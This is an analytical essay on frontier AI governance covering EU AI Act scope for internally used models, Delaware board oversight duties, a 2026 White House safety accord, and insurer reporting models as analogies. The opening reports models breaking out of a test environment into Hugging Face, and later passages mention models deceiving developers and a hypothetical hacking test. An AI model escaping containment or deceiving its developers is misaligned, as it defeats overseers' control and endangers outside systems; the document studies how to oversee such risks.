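In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Finding out that way would be hard to reconcile with a five-day deadline if the Code applied to the models involved, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in such cases.

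### Models that stay inside the company

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that only its developer uses, because the Act excludes research models that have not reached the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines both sides and concludes that the question is open.

The argument against coverage starts with Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. The Act covers an AI system (a model and the software around it) when a company places it on the market or "puts it into service". For a general-purpose model, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, applies this reasoning to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was still testing the models and did not intend to release them, so it is debatable whether the duties on documentation and safety testing applied.

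Pistillo finds the best answer in how companies use their models. An engineer's coding assistant is a system because it combines a model with tools and access to the company's code. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", and under Recital 97 of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a company places its model on the market when its European engineers start using the assistant, perhaps months before the public launch.

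Another option is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the developer's own business. Commission guidelines support this reading by giving a model used for internal processes as an example. Pistillo concedes that this reading strains the ordinary meaning and leaves little difference between the two phrases in Article 2. But excluding internal models would be odd too, because the Act could then cover in-house systems built on weak models and miss those built on the most capable ones.

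Two exceptions limit coverage. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which separates small, controlled experiments from research aimed at a product. Training a small model to study deception would probably be exempt, but using one to make a company's chips run more efficiently would not. The line is not always clear, because a scientific finding about a current model may be used in a later product. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system enters service, which on this reading covers work done before internal use but not the use itself.

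Pistillo's position is hardest to reconcile with another sentence of Recital 97, which exempts models used for purely internal processes unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company could argue that building its next model is an exempt internal process. The counterargument, that a company selling access to models has no product without building them, seems stronger, at least when the next model is meant for sale. It is also unclear what "in the Union" means for a company whose engineers all work in California.

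The Code's wording covers internal use only in part. The Model Report must describe a model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Its definition of a model also includes versions with few or no safeguards. If the company releases its model in the autumn, the report therefore has to cover what the engineers do with their own version. But a company has to write a report only when it is about to place a model on the market. If the company cancels the launch, the AI Office may receive no Model Report unless a reading like Pistillo's prevails.

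### Fines and the first months of enforcement

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover would be €300 million, far more than either state's maximum penalty for a violation. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Article 101 of the Act applies the same maximum fine to a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This clause appears alongside the duty to answer formal requests, so it most clearly covers a company's replies to the AI Office. If a company volunteered a misleading Model Report, the Commission might have to argue that the company had breached Article 55. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account a company's commitments under the Code.

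The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

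In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that article, says the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models' use. A complete Model Report should already contain much of this information. It is unclear whether the insufficient documents included Model Reports, or whether the companies believed they had to submit none for the models involved. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers also dispute how far the Act applies here.

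As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal cases that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It does not appear to have published a verdict on any company's Model Report. Companies therefore know which headings they must cover, but not how thorough their answers must be to satisfy the AI Office.

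### Where the European and state documents differ

A Model Report contains several things that no California or New York filing requires:

- a full argument for why the risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which it would fail;
- detailed evaluation results, with samples of the model's output;
- the outside evaluators' own reports, where available;
- the system prompt and the company's development plans for the next six months;
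- risks outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk, such as large-scale manipulation of voters.

The state filings include some information that a Model Report does not. The internal-use summary covers models that a company may never release, and by default it is due every three months, twice as often as the Code's regular updates. Both states also require an incident report when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Under the Code, the same event might count only as a near miss, which could require an updated Model Report if the model is on the market but would not by itself require an incident report. A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessment in a transparency report for every new frontier model it deploys, whereas the Code requires publication only when necessary.

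## What directors need to know and what they are given

A company could meet nearly every reporting duty in California, New York and Europe without its directors reading any of the documents. None of the three regimes requires management to show the board an internal-use summary, a Model Report or an incident report. Directors' need for information comes mainly from company law, which for most large American developers means Delaware law.

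### The duty of oversight

The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery. Caremark was a health-care company that had pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million for giving money to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement but wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for bringing them the information they need.

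In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith. A board that sets up a sensible system and still misses a danger has not breached the duty, and neither has one that makes a poor decision on good information. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for breaching this duty, because a breach counts as disloyalty.

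*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's most important risks. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Inspectors had found problems at its plants for years, and managers knew of positive listeria tests. According to the shareholders, none of this reached the board, which had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company replied that it was subject to food safety regulation and that managers discussed operations with the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" and the directors had to make their own effort to monitor it.

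Two years later, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that managers raised it with the board only when they chose to, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the main claims to proceed, both that the board had no system for overseeing safety and that it ignored the warning of the first crash. Boeing also pointed to its dealings with the aviation regulator, but the court held that satisfying a regulator does not show that the board has done its own job.

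In both cases, the judges were deciding whether the lawsuits could go ahead, so they had to assume the allegations were true. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Sending Cal OES a summary every quarter does not give an AI developer's board a reporting system. If the results of the safety team's hacking test reached the state but not the directors, the company would look much like Blue Bell.

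No Delaware court appears to have applied directors' duty of oversight to the risks of a frontier model, and the duty might not apply easily. Courts are more willing to find a breach when a company has broken the law than when it has taken a business risk that went badly. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but the shareholders had not shown bad faith or identified a law that the company had broken. Directors of AI developers would have more difficulty arguing that no law was broken now that SB 53 is in effect, because a company that ignores its own framework violates the statute.

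How central the models are to the business also matters. They are almost the whole business at Anthropic and OpenAI, as ice cream was at Blue Bell. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its money from advertising, so its directors could argue that frontier models are one important risk among several. That argument weakens as Alphabet puts its models into more of its products.

Officers have a similar duty. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that they must gather information within their area and report serious warnings upward. An executive who removed the hacking test from the board report to keep a launch on schedule could therefore be sued personally.

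Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests against a wider public purpose, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. OpenAI's operating company has the same form. Alphabet, Nvidia and Meta are ordinary Delaware corporations, although Meta reportedly considered moving to Texas in 2025. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, a Texas company. Texas courts may consult Delaware decisions but do not have to follow them, and a 2025 Texas law lets companies bar small shareholders from bringing suits of this kind.

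### What the frontier laws send to the board

Only one provision in the two state laws requires developers to give directors safety information. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, added by SB 53, requires large frontier developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously. These employees can report if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

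If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company need not share the disclosure with that person, but it must still share it with the other directors. This exception does not expressly forbid the company from showing the accusation to the accused, so a board that wants employees to trust the channel would need to add that prohibition itself.

Directors cannot rely on this channel to learn what the safety team knows. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who uses the model every day and sees it behave strangely may have no right to use the channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility. The channel is also for complaints rather than findings, so if the safety team thought managers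 were handling the hacking test properly, nobody would have a reason to report it and the directors would not hear about it this way.

Quarterly sharing can be too slow as well. Suppose a tester complains in early July that managers are playing down the result, and the company next shares disclosures with its directors at the end of September. If it brings the launch forward to mid-September, the directors will read the complaint after customers have the model.

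New York's law has no equivalent. In Europe, the main rule is Commitment 8 of the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it under the Code's model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
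| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the relevant business, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Giving the overseers an independent view of whether the risk work is adequate | Internal audit or a similar function, and outsiders where appropriate |

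Under the Code, a company that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled the measure. Smaller companies may assign oversight to a single director. Measure 8.2 also requires the board and senior management to oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, the company promotes a culture in which employees can challenge decisions about risk.

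Commitment 8 comes closer than either state law to requiring a board report, because overseeing a process requires information about it. But it lets the company decide what information to provide and when. It also allows the overseer to be an independent council outside the board. A company that gave such a council every Model Report and gave its directors a single slide could reasonably claim to have met the commitment, but the directors would still have their duty under Delaware law.

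### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary agreement that deals with boards more directly than any of the laws. Trump published the two-page text on Truth Social, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

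The accord has four layers, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows its wording closely. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, the company designates an independent committee of its board, which oversees the teams running the controls and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must also make sure the company fixes any problems that the teams or auditors identify.

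This goes further than Commitment 8. The overseer must be a committee of directors, and it must receive reports from an outside auditor or evaluator, whereas the Code's model arrangement includes outsiders only where appropriate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the boards as independently reviewing the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). By his description, a summary by management would not be enough.

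Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* instead describes the committee as reviewing "internal progress reports". That phrase, which does not appear in webindia123's account, suggests something weaker than an auditor's report. Directors might learn from a progress report that engineers have installed 9 of 12 planned controls, but an auditor's report should establish whether those nine work.

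The accord addresses whether the controls operate as intended, which is a narrower question than whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A monitoring system could work exactly as designed and still miss one attack in ten because its designers accepted that miss rate. The accord does not require the committee to see what regulators receive, set how often the committee must meet, or give it a veto over releases.

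The September text also contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
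| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check compliance |

The board meeting is the only item that the companies merely "aim" to achieve, and it has the same deadline as the minimum standards. A company that hires its auditor on 31 December would have a month before the committee meets, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Most committees will therefore probably begin with management's own account of standards that may be only days old. The meeting could still be useful if the directors use it to decide what the auditor should examine and when they expect its report.

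Trump called the accord morally binding, but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. The signatories accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense later. Existing law could still apply to what companies say about the accord. If a company falsely announced that a board committee had reviewed its controls for catastrophic risk, the announcement could violate California's ban on misleading statements.

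### What the companies' boards receive

The developers' current arrangements vary widely, and companies publish more about which bodies exist than about what those bodies read.

**Anthropic** calls its frontier AI framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer have made the main decisions under it. Under the versions in force in 2025, if they decided to go ahead with a model after a capability assessment, they first had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board also approved changes to the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports, which it committed to publishing every three to six months. These reports cover the company's models and safeguards together, so they give directors a regular account of risk that does not depend on a launch.

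The trust is an independent body whose special shares let it elect a majority of the directors, but it does not approve individual releases. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public also described a board safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That committee is well suited to handle the accord's fourth layer. The seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, but the trust will still choose most of the board.

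OpenAI has given a board committee the clearest power over releases. Its Safety and Security Committee receives briefings on the safety evaluations of major models and regular reports on technical assessments, and it can delay a launch until the company has dealt with its concerns. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group recommends what to do and senior managers decide. The committee can demand further information, and the board can reverse their decision. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the operating company. OpenAI may therefore have to explain how the committee fits the accord, under which each company designates a committee of its own board.

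A committee's powers are of little use if warnings do not reach it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. If managers did not pass those concerns to the board, a shareholder could argue that the board's reporting system had failed. If the directors heard the concerns and did not act, the shareholder could argue that the board had ignored a warning. A court would first want to see the committee's papers from those months.

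Google DeepMind does not have a listed company's board of its own. Its Frontier Safety Framework refers decisions to internal governance bodies, which have included a council on advanced AI safety made up of the company's own people. Alphabet's directors have the legal duty of oversight, and their audit and compliance committee handles major risks across the group. A finding from DeepMind therefore has to pass through its own management and Google's before it reaches a director, and managers at each level could shorten it. The framework does not appear to set a schedule for reporting to Alphabet's board.

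Meta's 2025 framework left model release decisions to senior managers. Meta's board has an audit and risk oversight committee, which could take on the accord's role. xAI's 2025 framework assigned risks to individual internal owners and appears to have given directors no specific part. Since xAI became part of SpaceX, SpaceX's board has had to oversee rockets, satellites and frontier models. SpaceX is on Stan's list of companies that agreed to the December deadlines, so the promised committee will presumably be drawn from that board.

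Directors at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX also have less power than they appear to have on paper, because founders control most of the votes. A committee can refuse to endorse a release, but Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk can replace its members. Meta's and Alphabet's directors still have a full duty of oversight. A director who cannot stop a decision can at least ask for the evidence, record an objection in the minutes and, as a last resort, resign.

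### How a study scored the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most detailed comparison of these arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and suggestions for improvement. The criteria come from an earlier SaferAI paper, which drew them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

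The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. The governance group includes board-level oversight, along with decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was only slightly higher, at 20%.

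Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, almost four times the median, and the gap between this score and the median was the widest of the four groups. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by adopting practices their competitors already use. This would help less with risk analysis, where it would bring a company to only 39%.

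The median score among the twelve companies for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the companies also scored zero on internal audit. Risk executives and internal auditors are the people most likely to tell a board bad news that the head of a product would rather leave out. Without them, directors depend for information on the managers they are supposed to oversee.

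The study also found that many frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. A director reading such a framework could not tell whether the board had any role in that decision.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with good habits and a short document would score badly. A company with poor habits and a thorough document could score well, because the researchers mostly recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Some of the scoring depends on judgement, and the benchmark is SaferAI's own. The study also predates SB 53's entry into force, the EU's enforcement powers and the accord, all of which gave companies reasons to revise their arrangements. The low scores are better evidence of how little companies had promised by the end of 2025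 than of what their directors were actually told.

### Questions that only directors can answer

A company uses a regulator's form to report what it assessed and what it concluded. Directors need that information too, but they also have to choose between courses of action, so they need to know what the company would give up under each one.

Managers want to release the model from the hacking test on 1 October with software that detects misuse but misses 10% of simulated attacks. Engineers could finish a much better detector in six weeks, but waiting for it would cost $120 million in lost sales. Suppose the safety team expects one attempt during those six weeks that could cause $1 billion in damage if the detector missed it. The expected damage from releasing on time is $100 million, slightly less than the cost of waiting. With two expected attempts, it is $200 million, and waiting looks much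 better.

The decision depends on whether to expect one attempt or two, which nobody can know with much confidence. A Model Report might contain that estimate, but it would not normally contain the lost sales. All losses are also counted equally in the calculation, although the company would lose the sales and people outside it would suffer most of the damage. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh those people's interests. Directors of an ordinary corporation have less explicit instructions, but they can still decide that a disaster would cost the company more than a late launch.

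The company may also have a cheaper option, such as releasing the model on time to a few hundred vetted customers or removing the tools that let it act on networks by itself. Management may leave both out of its paper if the sales team has already promised the full model to everyone. A director therefore needs to ask which options management rejected and who disagreed.

Delaying the launch would not stop engineers from using the model every day, as they already do. The directors have to decide separately whether that use should continue, with what restrictions, and who has the authority to stop it at night or over a weekend. In an internal-use summary, the company could correctly tell Cal OES that it had assessed the risk from internal use even if no one on the board had considered whether to accept that risk.

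Directors also need to know how a budget affects risk before they vote on it. The safety team may want computing power that the research team needs for the next model, or two more engineers to watch the logs. Regulators can ask whether a safeguard exists, but they do not set the company's budget. If the board approves a plan that gives the safety team half of what it requested, it has in effect decided to accept more risk.

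Directors also have to judge the people who advise them. They need to know whether the executive recommending a release will receive a bonus for meeting the date, whether the head of safety can speak to them without the chief executive in the room, and what test result would have led management to recommend a delay. If no result would have, the test had no bearing on the decision, however carefully the company reported it.

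## Choosing between one report, several versions and separate reports

Directors choosing a launch date and officials checking a company's compliance both need the result of the hacking test. The company can give both groups the same report, write a version for each from one shared record, or let separate teams write separate reports. Separate reports are probably what happens if a company never chooses.

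Insurers have dealt with this problem for years, because they must assess their own risks, use the assessment to run the business and report it to a supervisor. In New York, banks and insurers also report on cybersecurity to the department that will administer RAISE.

### The case for each design

In the earlier hacking test example, 3 of 100 break-in attempts succeeded, and the detection software misses 10% of attacks. Waiting six weeks for a better detector would cost $120 million in lost sales.

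If directors and regulators receive the same document, management cannot call a risk serious to one group and minor to the other. Directors who think the text plays down the danger can object before the company sends it. Anyone can check that the copies match, and the company has to make each correction only once. Separate reports would share much of their content anyway. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, argues that the same safety-critical information helps developers manage risk and helps governments write better rules.

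A single report is difficult because the board and the AI Office need some different material. The AI Office has no use for the sales lost to a delay, and few directors will read five random samples of output from every test. A report that included everything could run to hundreds of pages, but limiting it to what both readers need would leave out the cost of delay.

A common record avoids this because each version includes only what its reader needs. The board report would include the $120 million and the Model Report would include the samples, but both would give the 3 in 100 and the 10%. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend a similar arrangement for models that developers use in-house, with a high-level public report and a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They expect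 most of the cost to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up the process. Later reports should be cheap because they draw on existing material, although the paper doesn't measure the costs.

The weakness of this design is that somebody has to choose what each reader sees. The board might read that the model succeeded 3 times in 100 while Cal OES reads that it "rarely" succeeded. Both statements come from the same record, but they could give readers different views of the risk.

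Separate reports make it easier to catch errors. If the safety team misreads a test and enters the mistake in a common record, every version based on that record will repeat it. Two teams working from the raw logs might disagree, which would expose the error. Separate reports also let the board paper cover things that no regulator needs, such as whether the head of research has handled the problem well. But somebody has to read both reports to notice where they disagree, and in a busy company that may be nobody's job.

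### How insurers assess their own risks

In an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), an insurer examines the risks in its business plan and whether it has enough capital to survive them. For example, an insurer planning to double its home insurance business near a river would work out what a year of severe flooding might cost, whether it could still pay every claim, and what it would do if it couldn't.

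The idea came from Britain, where the insurance regulator introduced a version in 2005, according to *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* by NAMIC, an insurers' trade association. The European Union then included it in Solvency II, its main law on insurers' finances. In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws for the states, adopted one on the ORSA in 2012. Enacting it became a condition of accreditation for every state by January 2018, according to NAMIC.

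NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), or Model Act 505, requires insurers to assess their own risk and solvency at least once a year and whenever their risks change significantly. Smaller insurers are generally exempt. The others send a state insurance commissioner a confidential summary each year of how they manage risk, how large their main risks are, and whether the group has enough capital now and for the period of its business plan. They keep the supporting documents, which the commissioner can ask to see.

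NAIC (2014) revised its guidance manual to clarify that this summary should be based on the insurer's reporting to its board. The current manual, NAIC (2025), lets insurers tailor the format and some of the content for the regulator, as long as the content is based on their internal risk reporting. The board doesn't have to use the regulator's summary as its own risk report, and its own report may be more or less detailed. In effect, American insurers write versions for the board and the regulator from a common record.

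The Model Act also requires a signed attestation from the chief risk officer or another executive who oversees risk management. The executive must attest to the best of their knowledge that the insurer uses the process described in the summary. They must also attest that the board or the appropriate committee has received a copy. The Washington State Legislature enacted this requirement in nearly the same words, and *California Insurance Code Section 935.5* imposes it on insurers in California. California's SB 53 has no similar requirement for an AI developer's internal-use summary.

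This signature is a fairly weak guarantee. The officer doesn't attest that any director read the summary or that its figures are right. Directors also receive the regulator's version, but the regulator doesn't automatically receive theirs. Even so, the signature would fix a problem that the frontier laws leave open, because a director who received the Cal OES summary and the board report in the same week could notice that they disagreed.

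### What European insurers write

Article 45 of Solvency II requires an insurer to assess how much capital it needs given its own risks and strategy, and whether it will continuously meet the legal capital requirements. The insurer must also assess how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind those requirements. It must take the results into account in its strategic decisions and report them to its supervisor.

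The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national supervisors, says in its *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017 on Guidelines on own risk* (2015) that an insurer needs four documents for its own-risk assessment: a policy, a record of each assessment, an internal report and a supervisory report. The record must be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the work, and EIOPA expects it to show how the board challenged the results. The internal report must give directors enough detail to make strategic decisions.

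EIOPA's explanatory text also allows the first design. An insurer that thinks its internal report is detailed enough for the supervisor can submit it unchanged. The "single ORSA document" in the same guidelines is a different arrangement. It lets an insurance group, with its supervisors' approval, cover the parent company and some of its subsidiaries in one supervisory report, but it does not determine whether directors and supervisors read the same text.

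European insurers also publish a yearly report on their solvency and send supervisors a confidential one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (European Commission, 2015) requires the confidential report to follow the same structure as the public one and to include anything the supervisor allowed the insurer to leave out of the public report. Supervisors can therefore compare the two side by side to find what the public didn't see. AI developers could also use the same structure for a transparency report and its confidential counterpart, although no frontier law requires this.

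### Whether directors used the assessment

The European rules took effect in 2016, and national supervisors soon reviewed how insurers were following them. EIOPA (2017) summarised these reviews, reporting that most insurers had made good progress but that boards needed to play a more active part and use the assessment more visibly in strategic decisions.

EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a set of staff slides for a conference in Dublin, reports that in many cases insurers had not linked their risk assessments to the business model or to management decisions. Some had left out potential risks, and insurers relied too heavily on the standard formula, the supervisors' default method for calculating how much capital a company needs. A company that takes its supervisor's formula as its own view of risk has turned much of the exercise into compliance. An AI developer could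 make the same mistake by filling in every heading of the Code of Practice without asking what worries its own engineers.

The slides tell insurers that the ORSA is not "just a report" and that the process matters more than the final document. They also advise companies to show how they manage their risks instead of hiding them. EIOPA wanted insurers to describe their own assessments in the public reports instead of repeating the legal requirements, which suggests that some of those reports contained little beyond the requirements.

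These findings show that a legal duty can get an assessment written without getting directors to use it, but they don't show which design works best. EIOPA gave no percentages in either document, and it didn't compare insurers that sent supervisors their internal report with those that wrote a separate one. The reviews also covered only the first year or so under the new rules, when boards were still learning what to do with the assessment.

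EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA, to reduce administrative burdens. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines*, reports that about 83 of 294 guidelines would be deleted and that the revised set would apply from 30 January 2027. One of EIOPA's reasons is that some of the practices are now well established. The Actuarial Association of Europe, for which Hadjistyllis wrote, replies that insurers may behave consistently only because the guidelines exist. The same doubt applies to AI developers' voluntary reporting habits, which are much newer.

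### New York's cybersecurity rule

The New York Department of Financial Services has used a different arrangement since 2017 under its cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR 500, which covers the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. At least once a year, the chief information security officer must report in writing to the board or an equivalent body. The report covers the company's main cyber risks, how well its security programme works, any serious incidents and its plans to fix major weaknesses. The officer must also report significant problems promptly.

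The department doesn't routinely receive this report. Instead, by 15 April each year, the company files a short statement about the previous calendar year. The statement either certifies that the company materially complied with the rule, or admits that it didn't, lists the sections concerned and gives a timetable for fixing the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign it. The company must keep documents supporting the statement for five years in case the department wants to examine them.

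These are separate reports, but the same officer may be responsible for both. If the security officer tells the board in March that a subsidiary has never set up the login checks the rule requires, then signs a certificate of full compliance in April, the board paper will be evidence that the certificate was wrong. The department has fined companies over inaccurate certificates, so an officer has good reason to reread the board paper before signing.

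| Arrangement | What directors receive | What the supervisor receives | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US insurers' ORSA | Internal risk reports and a copy of the filing | A summary based on internal reporting | An executive's signature |
| EU insurers' ORSA | An internal report | A supervisory report, which can be the same document | A record that an outsider could evaluate |
| 23 NYCRR 500 | A yearly report on risks and weaknesses | A statement of compliance or non-compliance | Two signatures and five years of records |

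The DFS office could use its rulemaking power under RAISE to adopt something similar for AI developers. A yearly safety report to the board and a signed filing would be familiar to the department and fairly cheap to administer. But a certificate of compliance contains little about risk, so the filing would have to supplement the internal-use summary rather than replace it.

### Would staff write less candidly?

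The main objection to sharing reports is that people write differently when they know a regulator will read them. A tester might tell the board, "We think a skilled attacker would get past this detector, and we don't know why it fails." If the same report goes to the DFS office, which can pass summaries to the Attorney General, a lawyer may change the sentence to "The detector has areas for improvement." The directors, who can stop the launch, then lose the warning too. Separate reports would let them read the original sentence.

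A developer that expects to have to disclose what it learns about its own governance may also avoid examining its practices too closely. Charnock and colleagues attribute this point to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which made it in 2025. Such avoidance would be worse than cautious wording, because an alert director can still see where to ask questions from a weak sentence about the detector, but has nothing to ask about if nobody tests it.

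The argument against separate papers is that they let management tell each reader something different. Managers who want to launch on 1 October could tell the directors that the regulator knows about the detector and has raised no concerns, then tell the regulator that the board has reviewed the risk and accepted it. Both statements might be literally true even if neither audience had seen the 10% figure. The directors and the regulator would be relying on each other, and neither might have read the candid paper.

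The objection also depends on private board papers being candid. A safety team whose chief executive wants a launch already has a reason to soften its language, whoever else reads the paper. That team might write more candidly if a regulator were also reading, because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk now carries a penalty.

Some evidence on how outside readers affect candour comes from the US Federal Reserve. In 1993, members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed. Most had believed that the tapes were erased. The Federal Reserve then agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the discussions before and after, and found that less experienced members came better prepared but also became more inclined to conform. Their estimates suggested that the benefit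 of better preparation was larger. The Federal Reserve is an imperfect comparison for AI developers. Its transcripts become public, while an internal-use summary should stay confidential, but committee members, unlike AI developers, weren't risking a fine or a lawsuit over what they said.

Insurers raised the candour problem while NAIC was drafting the Model Act. NAIC believed the final text should satisfy the insurers' concerns about confidentiality, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012). The Act protects a filing in the commissioner's hands from public-records requests, subpoenas and use as evidence in private lawsuits, but the commissioner can still use it in regulatory or legal action. In Europe, under Solvency II, the ORSA itself does not set an insurer's capital requirement, so an insurer that admits to a larger risk doesn't automatically have to hold more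 capital.

AI developers have weaker protection. The public-records exemptions in SB 53 and RAISE prevent a journalist from obtaining an internal-use summary through a records request, but neither law appears to keep the summary out of private lawsuits as the Model Act does. Even the Model Act's wording refers to documents the state holds, so it may not protect the insurer's own copy of a board paper. Writing two reports wouldn't protect an AI developer either, since a court could order the company to produce both. Legal privilege may cover advice from lawyers, but it is unlikely to cover a test result merely because a lawyer received a copy.

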